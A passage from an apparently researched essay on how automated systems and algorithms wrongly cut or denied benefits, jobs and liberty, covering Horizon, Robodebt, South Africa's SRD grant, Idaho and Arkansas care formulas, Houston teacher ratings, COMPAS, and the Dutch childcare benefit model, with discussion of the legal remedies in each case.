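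His second judgment, in December 2019, was about the software. By then the Post Office had been required to disclose thousands of entries from Fujitsu's log of known errors, and experts for both sides had examined them. The judge found that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 was "not remotely robust", that bugs had caused shortfalls in branch accounts, and that Fujitsu staff could change those accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. Its replacement was somewhat better but still had significant faults.

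In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It held that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall shown by an unreliable accounting system as a real loss and leaving defendants to prove that no money was missing, which they could not do without disclosure. The court found that the trials had been unfair, and also that the failures were so serious that bringing the prosecutions at all had been an affront to justice.

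The Post Office obtained more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015, and Parliament passed an Act in 2024 that quashed most of those still standing. Other public bodies also brought cases, and Legal Cheek's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* (2025) puts the total of wrongful prosecutions at over 900. The 2024 Act left out the roughly 100 people whom the Department for Work and Pensions had prosecuted for alleged benefit fraud. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that the department was still reviewing their cases slowly in July 2026.

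Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, led a public inquiry and published the first volume of his final report in July 2025. He found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original Horizon system could make errors, while the Post Office kept up the fiction that Horizon's data was always accurate. He also found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of what happened.

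Horizon fits the argument about opacity fairly well. People tried and failed for nearly two decades to correct a result, then succeeded once a court made the Post Office disclose how the system had gone wrong. But this opacity was what Jenna Burrell calls deliberate secrecy, and a legal order could end it. Ignorance was also only part of the problem inside the Post Office. In 2013 one of its own barristers warned that Fujitsu's main expert witness had not told the courts about bugs he knew of. The convicted subpostmasters did not see that advice until 2020. In the meantime, the Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money fighting them in the High Court, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*.

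### Attempts to change the presumption

The presumption is still in force after the scandal. The Ministry of Justice took evidence on it from January to April 2025. Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025) proposed in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence* that the prosecution should have to show that its software is reliable, with closer scrutiny for more complex systems. Requiring the prosecution to show reliability seems right. Scaling scrutiny to complexity would save courts from holding a hearing over every text message, but it could let through a simple program that contains a bad assumption.

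The Ministry's main worry is delay. Fraud trials can involve thousands of digital documents, and prosecutors might have to prove that every phone and server had been working. In March 2026 members of the House of Lords proposed a compromise amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill. It would have let courts admit computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge. Courts could have admitted other computer evidence only if they were reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot told the House that France, Germany and India were all stricter than Britain and that "their criminal processes have not ground to a halt", as Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records.

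Baroness Kidron, another supporter, asked how people could prove a computer wrong without proper access to it, according to Parallel Parliament. Access would still matter if Parliament abolished the presumption, because a defendant who no longer had to disprove a printout might still need the error log to answer a confident expert.

Baroness Chakrabarti, who had proposed the amendment, withdrew it on 10 March after talks with the minister. Lord Arbuthnot had left his own meeting with the impression that the minister wanted to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases, rather than legislation. A month earlier, another minister, Lord Stockwood, had spoken of bringing the work to its "logical conclusion", according to GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*.

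The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee is responsible for those rules, and the minutes of its *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026) do not mention computer evidence. According to the minutes, members agreed that their rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. The presumption about computers also belongs to the common law, so new rules might require earlier disclosure of faults but probably could not abolish the presumption.

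Meanwhile the Post Office is defending convictions that rest on Capture, an accounting program that some branches used before Horizon, on a standalone computer with floppy disks. In March 2026 Lord Beamish, a Labour peer who helped to expose its faults, told the Lords that the first Capture case was going to the Court of Appeal. The convicted subpostmaster had already died, and Lord Beamish said the Post Office had chosen to oppose the appeal.

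### How Robodebt invented debts

Unlike Horizon, whose faults were accidental, Robodebt made its mistakes while working as its designers intended. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through an agency called Centrelink, used the scheme to look for people who had earned more than they reported. It compared what recipients had told Centrelink with what their employers had told the tax office.

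Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, so claimants reported their income fortnightly, while the tax office had a total from each employer, usually for a whole year. Before Robodebt, officials treated a mismatch between the two records as a reason to investigate, and could ask the employer for details. Under Robodebt, if the claimant did not supply the details, the program spread the employer's total evenly over the period on the tax record and treated the average as what she had earned every fortnight.

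Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of the year. She then loses her job and claims benefit for the remaining 13, with no income at all. She reports this correctly. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. (The real rates were more complicated.)

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
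|---|---|---|
| What she earned per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What averaging assigned per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she was entitled to per fortnight | Not claimed | A$600 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | Not claimed | A$150 |

With an assumed income of A$1,000, she is A$900 over the limit, so her benefit should have been A$450 lower. Over 13 fortnights that makes a debt of A$5,850. The department could also add a 10 per cent recovery fee, which brings her bill to A$6,435, although she actually owes nothing.

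Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. It goes wrong for people who have casual or seasonal jobs or work only part of the year, and they are especially likely to need benefits. The department was looking for overpayments, but the error can occasionally favour the claimant. If someone earned nothing one fortnight and A$200 the next, the average of A$100 would not reduce her benefit at all, so she would seem entitled to slightly more than she really was.

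Sales warns that governments may oversimplify a policy problem to make it easier to automate. Robodebt is a clear example. The law required the department to use what a person had earned in a particular fortnight. The tax data did not show this, so the department used a number it did have.

### Who had to prove the debt

Australian law required the department to establish that a person owed money before recovering any, but in practice Robodebt required people to prove that they did not. The department wrote to them about a difference in their records and asked them to confirm or correct their income online. They might have to find payslips from several years earlier, sometimes from a business that had closed. If they did not reply, or could not find the documents, the program used the average and the department demanded payment. The department passed some debts to private collectors and took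 others from people's tax refunds.

Deanna Amato, a local government worker in Melbourne, learned of her alleged debt of more than A$2,700 when the government took her tax refund. After she went to court, the department obtained her actual earnings and recalculated the debt at A$1.48.

The early letters did not make clear that the department would average the income of anyone who failed to reply. A person who received a bill for several thousand dollars might reasonably think she had made a mistake years ago, and many people paid. They faced a real gap in understanding, but one honest paragraph in the letter could have closed most of it. With the formula and her old bank statements, a claimant could have seen why the figure was wrong.

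Officials had little chance to correct it for her because the department had designed the process to go from data match to demand with little or no human involvement. This let the department pursue far more people than its investigators could have. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer at Centrelink, warned senior managers in 2017 that the process was producing debts people did not owe, but the scheme continued for more than two years afterwards.

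### Why tribunal losses did not stop the scheme

Some claimants worked out what had happened and took their cases to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could replace the department's decision with its own. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that an average was not evidence of what someone had earned in a given fortnight and so could not establish a debt. He decided several more cases the same way, as did other members.

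None of these decisions bound the department in other cases. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so a claimant in Perth would not have known that one in Sydney had won with the same argument. The department could have appealed to the tribunal's higher level, which sat in public and published its reasons, but it accepted each loss and went on averaging other claimants' income.

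This suggests that reasons and a right of appeal are not enough. The claimants who won understood the decisions against them, as did the independent reviewers who changed the results, but these reviews had no effect on the formula. A department that loses one case in a thousand on appeal has little financial reason to change a program that still brings in money from the other 999.

The scheme ended when Amato's challenge reached the Federal Court, which sat in public, in November 2019. The government conceded, and the court declared that the department had no material capable of showing that she owed the debt. The same reasoning applied to any debt based on averaging alone. The department had stopped raising such debts a few days before the declaration.

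### What officials knew

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. Commissioner Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

In 2014, before the scheme began, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, received advice from its own lawyers that averaging income in this way did not comply with the law. The 2015 proposal to ministers left out the need for new legislation. In 2018 an outside law firm prepared draft advice that also cast serious doubt on averaging, and the department left it as a draft.

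iTnews' *Gov offers another $475m compensation for Robodebt victims* reports that the Commission found officials had engaged "in behaviour designed to mislead and impede the Ombudsman" during investigations into Robodebt. Saudi Gazette's *Record payout for victims of 'illegal and immoral' Australian welfare scheme*, a reprinted BBC report, says the Commission also found evidence that senior public servants who designed and ran the scheme knew it was unlawful, and heard that the scheme had led to at least three suicides.

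Robodebt counts against the idea that people become subordinate to a system mainly because nobody understands it. The lawyers and tribunal members understood both the calculation and the law, and the claimants who did not had the least power to stop the scheme. Better explanations would have spared many of these claimants from paying, but the department could still have kept sending letters.

Holmes made 57 recommendations. For automated decisions, she recommended that people have a clear route to review, and that departments explain in plain language on their websites that they use automation and how it works. She also recommended that departments publish the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them, and that a body monitor and audit automated decisions. The audit body is probably the most important recommendation, because lawyers and journalists had worked out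 Robodebt's flaw by early 2017 but could not stop the scheme. The government accepted the recommendations, some only in principle. It had yet to carry out these reforms when it gave aged care assessors an algorithm whose results they are not allowed to change.

### What the government has paid back

In 2020 the Australian government settled a class action by agreeing to return more than A$720 million that it had unlawfully collected, drop demands for another A$400 million and pay A$112 million in compensation, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*. The claimants' lawyers reopened the case after the Royal Commission uncovered what officials had known. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to the Federal Court's approval.

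The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* puts the total cost at about A$2.4 billion. Refunded or cancelled debts account for A$1.76 billion of this, and the rest is compensation, legal fees and administration. The government had expected the scheme to recover about A$1.7 billion.

### South Africa's bank check

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress (SRD) grant gives applicants less chance to explain themselves than Robodebt did, which at least let people send in payslips. The government introduced the grant in 2020 for people who had lost their livelihoods in the pandemic. It now pays R370 a month to people with almost no income, and about nine million people are approved for it. In June 2026, the 14 basic foods whose prices the newspaper Daily Maverick tracks cost R414.86, more than a month's grant.

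People can apply for the grant only online. The South African Social Security Agency (Sassa) compares their details with government databases, and banks check whether the money paid into their accounts that month exceeds the limit. If it does, Sassa refuses the grant. Buhle Sibya, an unemployed mother in KwaZulu-Natal, received the grant from 2021 until January 2023, when Sassa told her that the bank check had found additional income. Daily Maverick's *A peak behind South Africa’s digitalised grants system* (2026) reports her testimony that the only money she had received was R1,000 towards her mother's burial.

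She knew why Sassa had refused her, so opacity was not her main difficulty. She could have explained the deposit in one sentence, but no one asked her to. Two lawyers who represented an outside organisation in the later appeal write in Daily Maverick that a deposit could equally be a loan, a payment from a savings club, or money for a relative without a bank account. The rule is clear and the bank's figure may be accurate. The mistake is treating every deposit as income, and an applicant cannot correct that by understanding the system better.

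The Department of Social Development defends the bank check as one of its most effective and accurate ways to find out what an applicant had in a particular month. The check may be accurate about the balance but much less accurate about the person's means. Sassa's checks on other social grants give some indication of this. Daily Maverick's *The banks and the costs of verifying social grant recipients* (2026) reports that by December 2025 Sassa had checked the bank accounts of six million clients. Those and other financial checks led it to review more than 290,000 people's grants, and it cancelled 34,661 of them, or about one in eight. Some reviews may have been unfinished, so the final share could be higher. Even so, a suspicious record evidently did not by itself show that someone should lose a grant.

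The Institute for Economic Justice, a research organisation, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants took the government to court in 2023. On 23 January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court in Pretoria ruled that the bank check, the database checks and the online-only application were unlawful. He also found that the government had a motive for them. It had set a fixed budget for the grant, and the department and Sassa had stayed within it "by reducing the uptake of deserving and qualifying people", according to the judgment, quoted in Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (2026). If he was right, more accurate software would not solve the problem, because wrongful refusals helped the government stay within its budget.

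The government appealed, which suspended the order. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that at the hearing on 25 August 2026 the campaigners argued that the databases wrongly excluded people 33 per cent of the time and that 99 per cent of appeals failed. Appeals would fail at that rate if Sassa's refusals were nearly always correct, or if an appeal merely compared the same deposit with the same limit again. If the error rate is as high as the campaigners allege, the second explanation is much more likely.

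Bizcommunity's *Sassa’s R370-a-month grant has its day in the Supreme Court of Appeal* reports that the court reserved judgment. The court had published no ruling by mid-September. While the order remains suspended, Sassa can keep using the bank check to refuse applications.

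## Care hours set by formula in Idaho and Arkansas

South Africa's grant applicants knew which rule had excluded them, but Idaho refused to disclose the formula it used to cut care budgets for disabled adults around 2011, in some cases by 42 per cent. In 2016 Arkansas began making a similar decision with a formula that its own senior officials could not explain. Both states ran their home care programmes under Medicaid, the American health insurance scheme for people on low incomes, which states administer and the federal government partly funds. The programmes pay for help with tasks such as washing, dressing and eating, so that people can live at home instead of in an institution.

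### How Idaho calculated a care budget

Judge B. Lynn Winmill of the US District Court for the District of Idaho described the process in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016). Once a year, an assessor working for a state contractor visited each participant, usually with a guardian or relative present, and filled out a form of about six pages. For toilet use, for example, the assessor could choose independent, supervision, assistance or total support. The assessor then entered the answers into a program that assigned a dollar amount to each one.

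The program started from a fixed sum and added or subtracted an amount for each answer. One participant, K.C., started at $24,476.75. The program subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age and added $8,881.87 because of her living situation, which brought her to $30,167.94 before the program processed her other answers. The final total was the most the state would spend on her that year. Anyone with the list of amounts could have done the sum by hand. But statistical software had estimated those amounts from past participants' records, so the program was a learned model, though a very simple one.

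The assessor recorded needs but had no say over the budget. Participants had to write a care plan that fitted the budget and acknowledge that the amount was fixed. If a care manager rejected the plan, a hearing officer could ask the manager to reconsider but could not raise the budget. The department had once let staff review the program's figures, and they raised 62 per cent of the budgets they reviewed, but it abolished these reviews. People with good grounds for complaint were presumably more likely to request a review, so this does not mean that 62 per cent of all budgets were too low.

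### What the formula was based on

Lecher (2018), in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, reports that Idaho called its formula a trade secret, although it had built the formula in-house. The Idaho branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued in 2012. Judge Winmill barred the department from cutting budgets until it sent proper notices and let participants copy the documents behind the calculation. ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance* indicates how much money was at stake.

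Once the participants' lawyers and experts could examine the tool, they found that the main problem was its data, and the department's analyst confirmed much of this under questioning. The department had started with 3,512 records from 2009 and 2010 and discarded about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong. In 643 of the rest, the Medicaid number matched nobody in the department's systems. One record gave a participant a budget of $24 million. The software could use only 733 records, about a fifth of the original number, and the area around the city of Caldwell was underrepresented among them.

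The department argued that 733 records were still enough for a statistically sound result. That might be true if the missing records were a random selection, but the shortage around Caldwell suggests they weren't. Winmill thought so many known errors suggested there were undiscovered ones too.

The department itself estimated that the tool would give 10 to 15 per cent of participants too little, or 360 to 540 people in a programme of about 3,600. It had never checked how many budgets were actually too small, and it had not recalculated the tool every year, although it knew it should. A programme manager testified that the department had meant to test the tool regularly but had received legal advice to stop during the case.

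### Why Idaho's process violated due process

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids states to take a person's property without due process of law, and courts count a benefit that someone already receives as property. Judges decide how much process a person is due by weighing what she stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to produce mistakes, how much extra safeguards would help, and the burden those safeguards would place on the government.

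Winmill held that the tool was unreliable enough to deprive people of benefits arbitrarily. The department expected it to fail at least one participant in ten, so a good appeal process was essential, and Idaho's was poor. A programme manager could raise a budget only if the participant's "health and safety" required it, but neither the legislature nor the department had defined the phrase. Participants who lost at this stage received no reasons. The department also banned one of the assessment booklets from hearings because a publisher held the copyright. Assessors copied scores from this booklet by hand, and a difference of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars.

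Most participants could not have used the papers without help, even if they had received them all. A coordinator who helped them testified that most of her clients could not read the notice. The department paid nobody specifically to pursue appeals for the 859 participants who had neither a guardian nor a close relative living with them. When a lawyer asked the programme manager how the department made sure that such people's appeals were filed, she replied, "I'm not aware that we do anything."

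Winmill ordered the department to plan how, before confirming a cut, it would get a commitment from a competent helper for each participant. This is more demanding than a duty to send out an explanation. It is also more realistic, because a disabled person may never understand the formula and so needs someone on her side who can.

The people deciding appeals also needed help. Richard Eppink, the ACLU's lawyer, told Lecher that they would look at a figure and conclude that it was beyond their "authority" and "expertise" to question it. Such an official is subordinate to the formula in law as well as in practice, and explaining the formula to her would fix only her lack of expertise.

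In a 2016 settlement, the department agreed to develop a new system, define "health and safety" in writing and let participants copy their assessments. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the state has not yet introduced a fair replacement, and in 2024, 12 years into the case, the court appointed a special master, an outside expert who works with the parties, to speed up the process.

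### Arkansas takes the decision from its nurses

For about 17 years, nurses employed by the Arkansas Department of Human Services visited disabled and elderly people and used their professional judgement to decide how many hours of care each one needed. The Arkansas Supreme Court's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017) describes what replaced this in January 2016. A nurse still asked 286 questions, but an algorithm then placed the person in one of 23 groups, each with a set number of hours between six and 81 a week. The nurse could not move anyone to another group, whatever she saw in the home. (Australia later put its aged care assessors in a similar position.)

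Arkansas's algorithm came from InterRAI, a non-profit coalition of health researchers. Unlike Idaho's, it was rule-based, a long flowchart that used only about 60 of the answers. The researchers determined how much care one group should get relative to another, but the state set the number of hours. *ARChoices*, a guide by the Legal Aid of Arkansas lawyers who fought the cuts, reports that the department admitted losing the data it had used to set the hours.

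Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, had been getting 56 hours of care a week. In 2016 a nurse typed in her answers and told her she would now get 32, although her condition had not improved. Lecher writes that neither Dobbs nor the nurse seemed to understand what had happened. Another recipient, Louella Jones, went from 40 hours to 19. She testified that she had gone without food because she couldn't prepare meals, and had been left in soiled clothes.

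The department's figures for the first four months show that 47 per cent of recipients had their hours cut and 43 per cent had them increased. Legal Aid puts the number of people cut at about 4,000, which applies the 47 per cent to the whole programme. But the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reports that the department had done only 2,643 reassessments by then, so the number already cut was nearer 1,240. The department never published the size of the cuts and increases. Most of the people who came to Legal Aid had been getting 40 hours or more, which suggests that the most disabled people lost the most, although people with large cuts were also the most likely to look for a lawyer.

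The state defended the change by calling the old system arbitrary and open to favouritism. Recipients replied that the state had no evidence of this. Nurses may well have differed in how generous they were, but the state could have checked that by having two of them assess the same person.

### Errors that came out in court

Nurses scored many tasks from 0, for someone who needed no help, to 6, for someone who depended on others completely. A 3 meant "limited assistance" and a 4 meant "extensive assistance", and two careful nurses might easily disagree about which applied. For some people, a 3 instead of a 4 on any one of a few items meant dozens fewer hours of care a month.

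Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid, kept a list of strange results. One assessor recorded no foot problems for a man because he had no feet. De Liban also found that catching pneumonia could move a person into a group that received fewer care hours. Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who leads InterRAI, denied this and said the algorithm accounted for it.

The most serious errors were in the software a contractor wrote to run the algorithm. During the federal trial in 2016, De Liban asked Fries to work out by hand which group Ethel Jacobs, a 90-year-old plaintiff, belonged in. His answer differed from the department's, and the state's lawyer then admitted that the department had been using the wrong calculation. The contractor had installed a version that left out diabetes. Fries later reported that this had affected about 19 per cent of recipients, but he would not call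 it an error because New York had chosen the same version. The contractor admitted a separate mistake in coding cerebral palsy, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people, mostly too few hours.

In internal emails, department officials discussed whether people who had not appealed had given up their right to the missing hours. De Liban asked how anyone could have appealed over a software fault that the department itself had not noticed. One official eventually wrote that compensating those who had not appealed "feels like the right thing to do".

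Nurses told recipients that the computer had made the decision. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas, the head of the responsible division and senior members of his staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm, could not explain it and knew of nobody in the department who could. The algorithm was too complex for the people who relied on it, as Rosenberg had argued of other systems in 1980, but it filled fewer than 20 printed pages, and Fries could apply it during a courtroom break.

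Fries compared the algorithm to his washing machine, which isn't simple either, and said people would have to trust that "a bunch of smart people" had found the right way to do it. But the owner of a washing machine can see whether the clothes are clean, while Dobbs couldn't tell whether her 32 hours were what the algorithm should have given her.

The courts never ruled on whether the algorithm was a fair way to allocate care. In 2016 a federal judge found that the department had not given recipients adequate notice of the change (Legal Aid of Arkansas, 2016). The department improved its notices and went back to cutting hours with the same algorithm. Legal Aid then sued in state court over how the department had adopted the rule. In its public notice, the department had mentioned the merger of two programmes and a higher pay rate but not the algorithm, and it had told recipients by letter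 that only the name of their services was changing. In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting Jones and six others.

In May 2018 a judge barred the department from using the formula until it had adopted the rule properly. A federal official told the state that it could not go back to nurses' discretion, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The department reissued the rule as an emergency measure and the judge held it in contempt, but the state's supreme court reversed that finding in 2019 (*Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, Justia). Meanwhile the department had made another rule with proper notice, which was all the law required, and the judge lifted the ban, although legislators had told recipients that this was not the system they wanted.

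### Scores that Houston's teachers could not check

Idaho and Arkansas could obtain their own formulas, but Houston's school district could not obtain the one it used to rate teachers because the software company SAS owned it. Nine teachers and their union challenged these ratings, which the district had used in deciding whom to dismiss, in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a case in the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas.

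SAS compared the progress of a teacher's pupils in standardised tests with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. The district classed teachers who scored below −2 as ineffective and aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of them. A teacher who scored −2.01 was therefore more likely to lose her job than one who scored −1.99, though the difference between their scores was meaningless.

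SAS would not show its code to the district, and the district never audited the scores. The teachers' expert saw much more of the code than any teacher could, but still could not reproduce the scores. The district would not correct a single teacher's score because it would have had to pay SAS to rerun the whole analysis, which might have changed every other teacher's score.

Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith relied on a 1982 case in which two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs over drug tests. The samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested, and an appeal court held that this made their dismissal unfair. Smith thought that teachers needed a similar chance to check their scores. He thought the district should stop using a secret score if it could not use it fairly, but that SAS did not have to reveal its secrets.

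The ruling let the teachers take their claim to trial, and the district settled that October. The American Federation of Teachers concluded that the settlement would end dismissals based on such scores, because the district had no contractor able and willing to meet the court's standard. Smith had rejected the teachers' other claims, including that the scores were an irrational way to judge them, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". An authority may therefore use a fairly bad formula, as long as people can check whether it applied the formula correctly.

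### A secret score at sentencing

A year earlier, in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court had accepted the use of a secret score in sentencing a man to prison. The score came from COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending that Sarid and Ben-Zvi discuss. Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him a high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge cited the rating, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when he ruled out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison and five of supervision.

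The company that made COMPAS would not disclose how the software weighed the facts, and Loomis argued that he could not tell whether his score was accurate. The court replied that he had received the same report as the judge, with 21 questions and answers about his record, and could have corrected any wrong answers. He could have disputed that he had 12 previous arrests, for instance, but he had no way to dispute how much those arrests should add to his score.

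The secrecy also affected the court's reasoning. Loomis objected that COMPAS used his sex. The sides disagreed about whether it treated being male as a risk factor or only compared men with other men, and the court rejected his objection without finding out which was true.

It did limit how judges may use the score. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the determining factor in whether a person can safely live in the community, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports to judges must also carry warnings, including that the company keeps its method secret, that scores describe groups and not individuals, and that some studies have asked whether the tool rates too many people from minorities as high risk. ProPublica quotes the law professor Christopher Slobogin, who doubted that this would change much because a high score would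 still make a light sentence less likely. A general warning also doesn't help a judge tell whether a particular score is wrong.

### Why the courts differed

Much depended on how far the formula determined the result. Idaho's figure was an upper limit, and Houston had made low scores an official ground for dismissal. In Wisconsin, the sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and Loomis's lawyer accepted that the other factors could support it. But a judge's account of what influenced him is not very reliable, particularly if he cited the score among his reasons at the time.

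The courts also had different evidence. Idaho's participants had the formula and could point to faulty records. Loomis's expert testified that courts did not know whether COMPAS compared defendants with people from Wisconsin, New York or California, but Loomis could not show a mistake in his own score without the information he was asking for. Smith avoided this problem in Houston by treating the impossibility of checking a score as the injury itself. His approach seems better, because otherwise the most secretive systems would be the hardest to challenge.

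The law gave the judges different questions as well. Care recipients and most of the Houston teachers were defending something that American courts treat as property, and they wanted to stop a policy. Loomis wanted a new sentence, in an area where judges have wide discretion and the ordinary rules of evidence do not apply. The Arkansas state case turned on public notice of new rules. (Some European courts have ordered disclosure on other legal grounds.)

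### A lawyer, an expert and the formula

In each case where someone found the errors in a formula, they had a lawyer, an expert and access to the formula. Loomis and the Houston teachers had lawyers and experts but could not establish whether their scores were right. People who appealed without this help did badly. In Arkansas, only nine of 196 people who appealed at one stage won, and most of them were Legal Aid clients who won on procedural grounds.

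Few affected people personally had a lawyer, an expert and the formula. If the Arkansas algorithm cut hours for 47 per cent of the roughly 8,200 people the programme could take, about 3,900 people lost hours. About 100 recipients came to Legal Aid in a year, which is less than 3 per cent of that number, and the two lawsuits had eight named plaintiffs in total, or about 0.2 per cent. In Idaho, 16 of about 3,600 people represented the rest, or 0.4 per cent. These figures are rough, and others may have found help elsewhere, but the share who had all three was probably well below 1 per cent.

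A successful group case can protect everyone else affected. Winmill's orders covered all of Idaho's participants, whereas Tech Policy Press points out that winning an individual appeal leaves the algorithm unchanged, as Robodebt's tribunal cases had already shown. But group cases are expensive. Winmill awarded the participants' lawyers just over $400,000 for four years' work, not including their work on the motions he was deciding.

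### AI checks on treatment and food stamps

American agencies have since begun to use AI in much larger programmes. In January 2026 Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme for people over 65 and some disabled people, started a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in six states. Before Medicare pays for certain treatments, such as skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators, companies use AI to help check whether the treatments meet its rules. The companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, so they have a financial reason to refuse approval.

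Under the rules published before the launch, a clinician must confirm each refusal, and the company must tell the doctor or clinic what was missing or did not meet the rules. The doctor can resubmit the request any number of times, but nobody can formally appeal unless the doctor provides the treatment anyway and Medicare then refuses to pay. A patient who can't risk the bill may therefore never reach an appeal. Raw Story quotes an official as saying that automated tools would "support, not replace, clinically sound decision-making". It also reports that private health insurers make similar claims about human review, and that some scholars doubt the review routinely happens.

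States are also adopting AI to check claims for food stamps, the federal grocery benefit for people on low incomes. Marketplace reports that they are spending millions of dollars on untested systems to scan applications for possible mistakes, because stricter rules penalise states with too many payment errors. The error rate counts people who receive the wrong amount but not people wrongly refused, so a state can improve its rate by refusing doubtful claims, even when the applicant is entitled to help.

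On paper, food stamp claimants have better protection than WISeR patients. A state must give written reasons for a refusal, and must normally send notice at least ten days before it cuts an existing benefit. The claimant has 90 days to ask for a hearing, and can keep her benefit in the meantime if she asks before the cut takes effect. A new applicant can also get a hearing, but receives no food stamps while she waits. These rules predate the AI checks and do not require a state to disclose that software flagged a claim, or why.

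*The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion piece in The Contrarian, argues that agencies often respect such rights only in form, by giving a code as the reason or keeping the logic secret. A food stamp claimant might still be able to contest a decision without knowing the logic if the notice states which fact the agency got wrong, such as her rent or wages, because she can send in a lease or payslip. If the notice states only that her application contained a discrepancy, she has to guess what it was, just as people in Idaho had to guess why their budgets had fallen.

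## Dutch welfare risk scores: officials who were not told why a case was flagged

Neither the Dutch parents who claimed childcare benefit nor the officials who handled their claims knew why a claim had been selected for checking. From 2013 to 2019, the benefits office of the Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model to choose which applications its staff should check. During those years the office also falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and made many of them repay all the benefit they had received. Most of the debts probably had other causes, although the model contributed to the scandal and is often blamed for it.

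### How the model ranked applications

The Dutch state reimburses parents who work or study for part of the cost of registered childcare, up to 96 per cent for those on low incomes. It pays in advance and works out afterwards how much the parent was entitled to.

Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter from the junior finance minister to parliament, explains how the model worked. Each month, before the office paid out, the model gave every new or amended application a score from 0 to 1 for the risk that it contained a mistake. Staff had trained it on past applications that officials had found correct or incorrect, and it gave a large weight to facts that were much more common in the incorrect ones. For example, if parents who lived more than 10 kilometres from their childcare made more mistakes, a long distance raised the score. The model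 also considered income, existing benefit debts, the number of children and whether the parent had a partner. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90 per cent of applications scored below 0.2.

Not having Dutch citizenship also raised the score, though people with both Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch. The office included this factor partly because a criminal gang had registered Bulgarians at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names, and partly because staff thought foreigners made more mistakes when applying. As the model's data came to include more correct applications from foreigners, citizenship became less useful for predicting mistakes, and the office removed it from the childcare model in October 2018.

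The model learned to predict mistakes rather than fraud. Many of its later training examples were applications it had selected, so the kinds of people it already rated as high risk were likely to be overrepresented, although the office added some random cases. A small parental contribution towards the childcare bill often raised the score considerably, and parents on low incomes pay small contributions. The office found that single parents, people without Dutch nationality and families with incomes under €20,000 were overrepresented among the 1,000 highest scores. The ministry attributes this partly to poorer families receiving larger benefits, but does not rule out bias.

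### What the official knew

The Dutch benefits office gave its staff the 100 highest-scoring applications to check, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The officials saw neither the scores nor the reasons for them. Hiding the scores, as the British model for Universal Credit advances also does, at least prevents officials from deferring to a number, as people in some experiments have done. But because the Dutch officials did not know what had looked suspicious, they could not check it first or tell the parent what it was.

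Instead, she compared the whole application with the legal requirements and asked for documents if something seemed wrong. The Dutch Ministry of Finance admits that the office wrongly reduced people's benefits when documents did not arrive or when its own staff failed to record them properly.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that parents who asked what was incorrect or missing often got no answer. The model's opacity explains only part of this. Nobody handling a case could explain why the model had selected it, but the official had personally decided which requirement the parent had failed to meet and could have told the parent. The score did not bind the official, who had the power to approve the application.

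Sources disagree about whether a check suspended payments. Amnesty International says they were suspended as soon as a claim was selected. The Ministerie van Financiën says new applicants sometimes waited several months for their first payment, while existing claimants kept receiving their old amount and waited only for any increase they had requested. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also describes a delay in paying the new amount, which fits the ministry's account better. Even on that account, a low-income parent could get into debt while waiting for a first payment, because she still had to pay the nursery.

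### How a small mistake became a large debt

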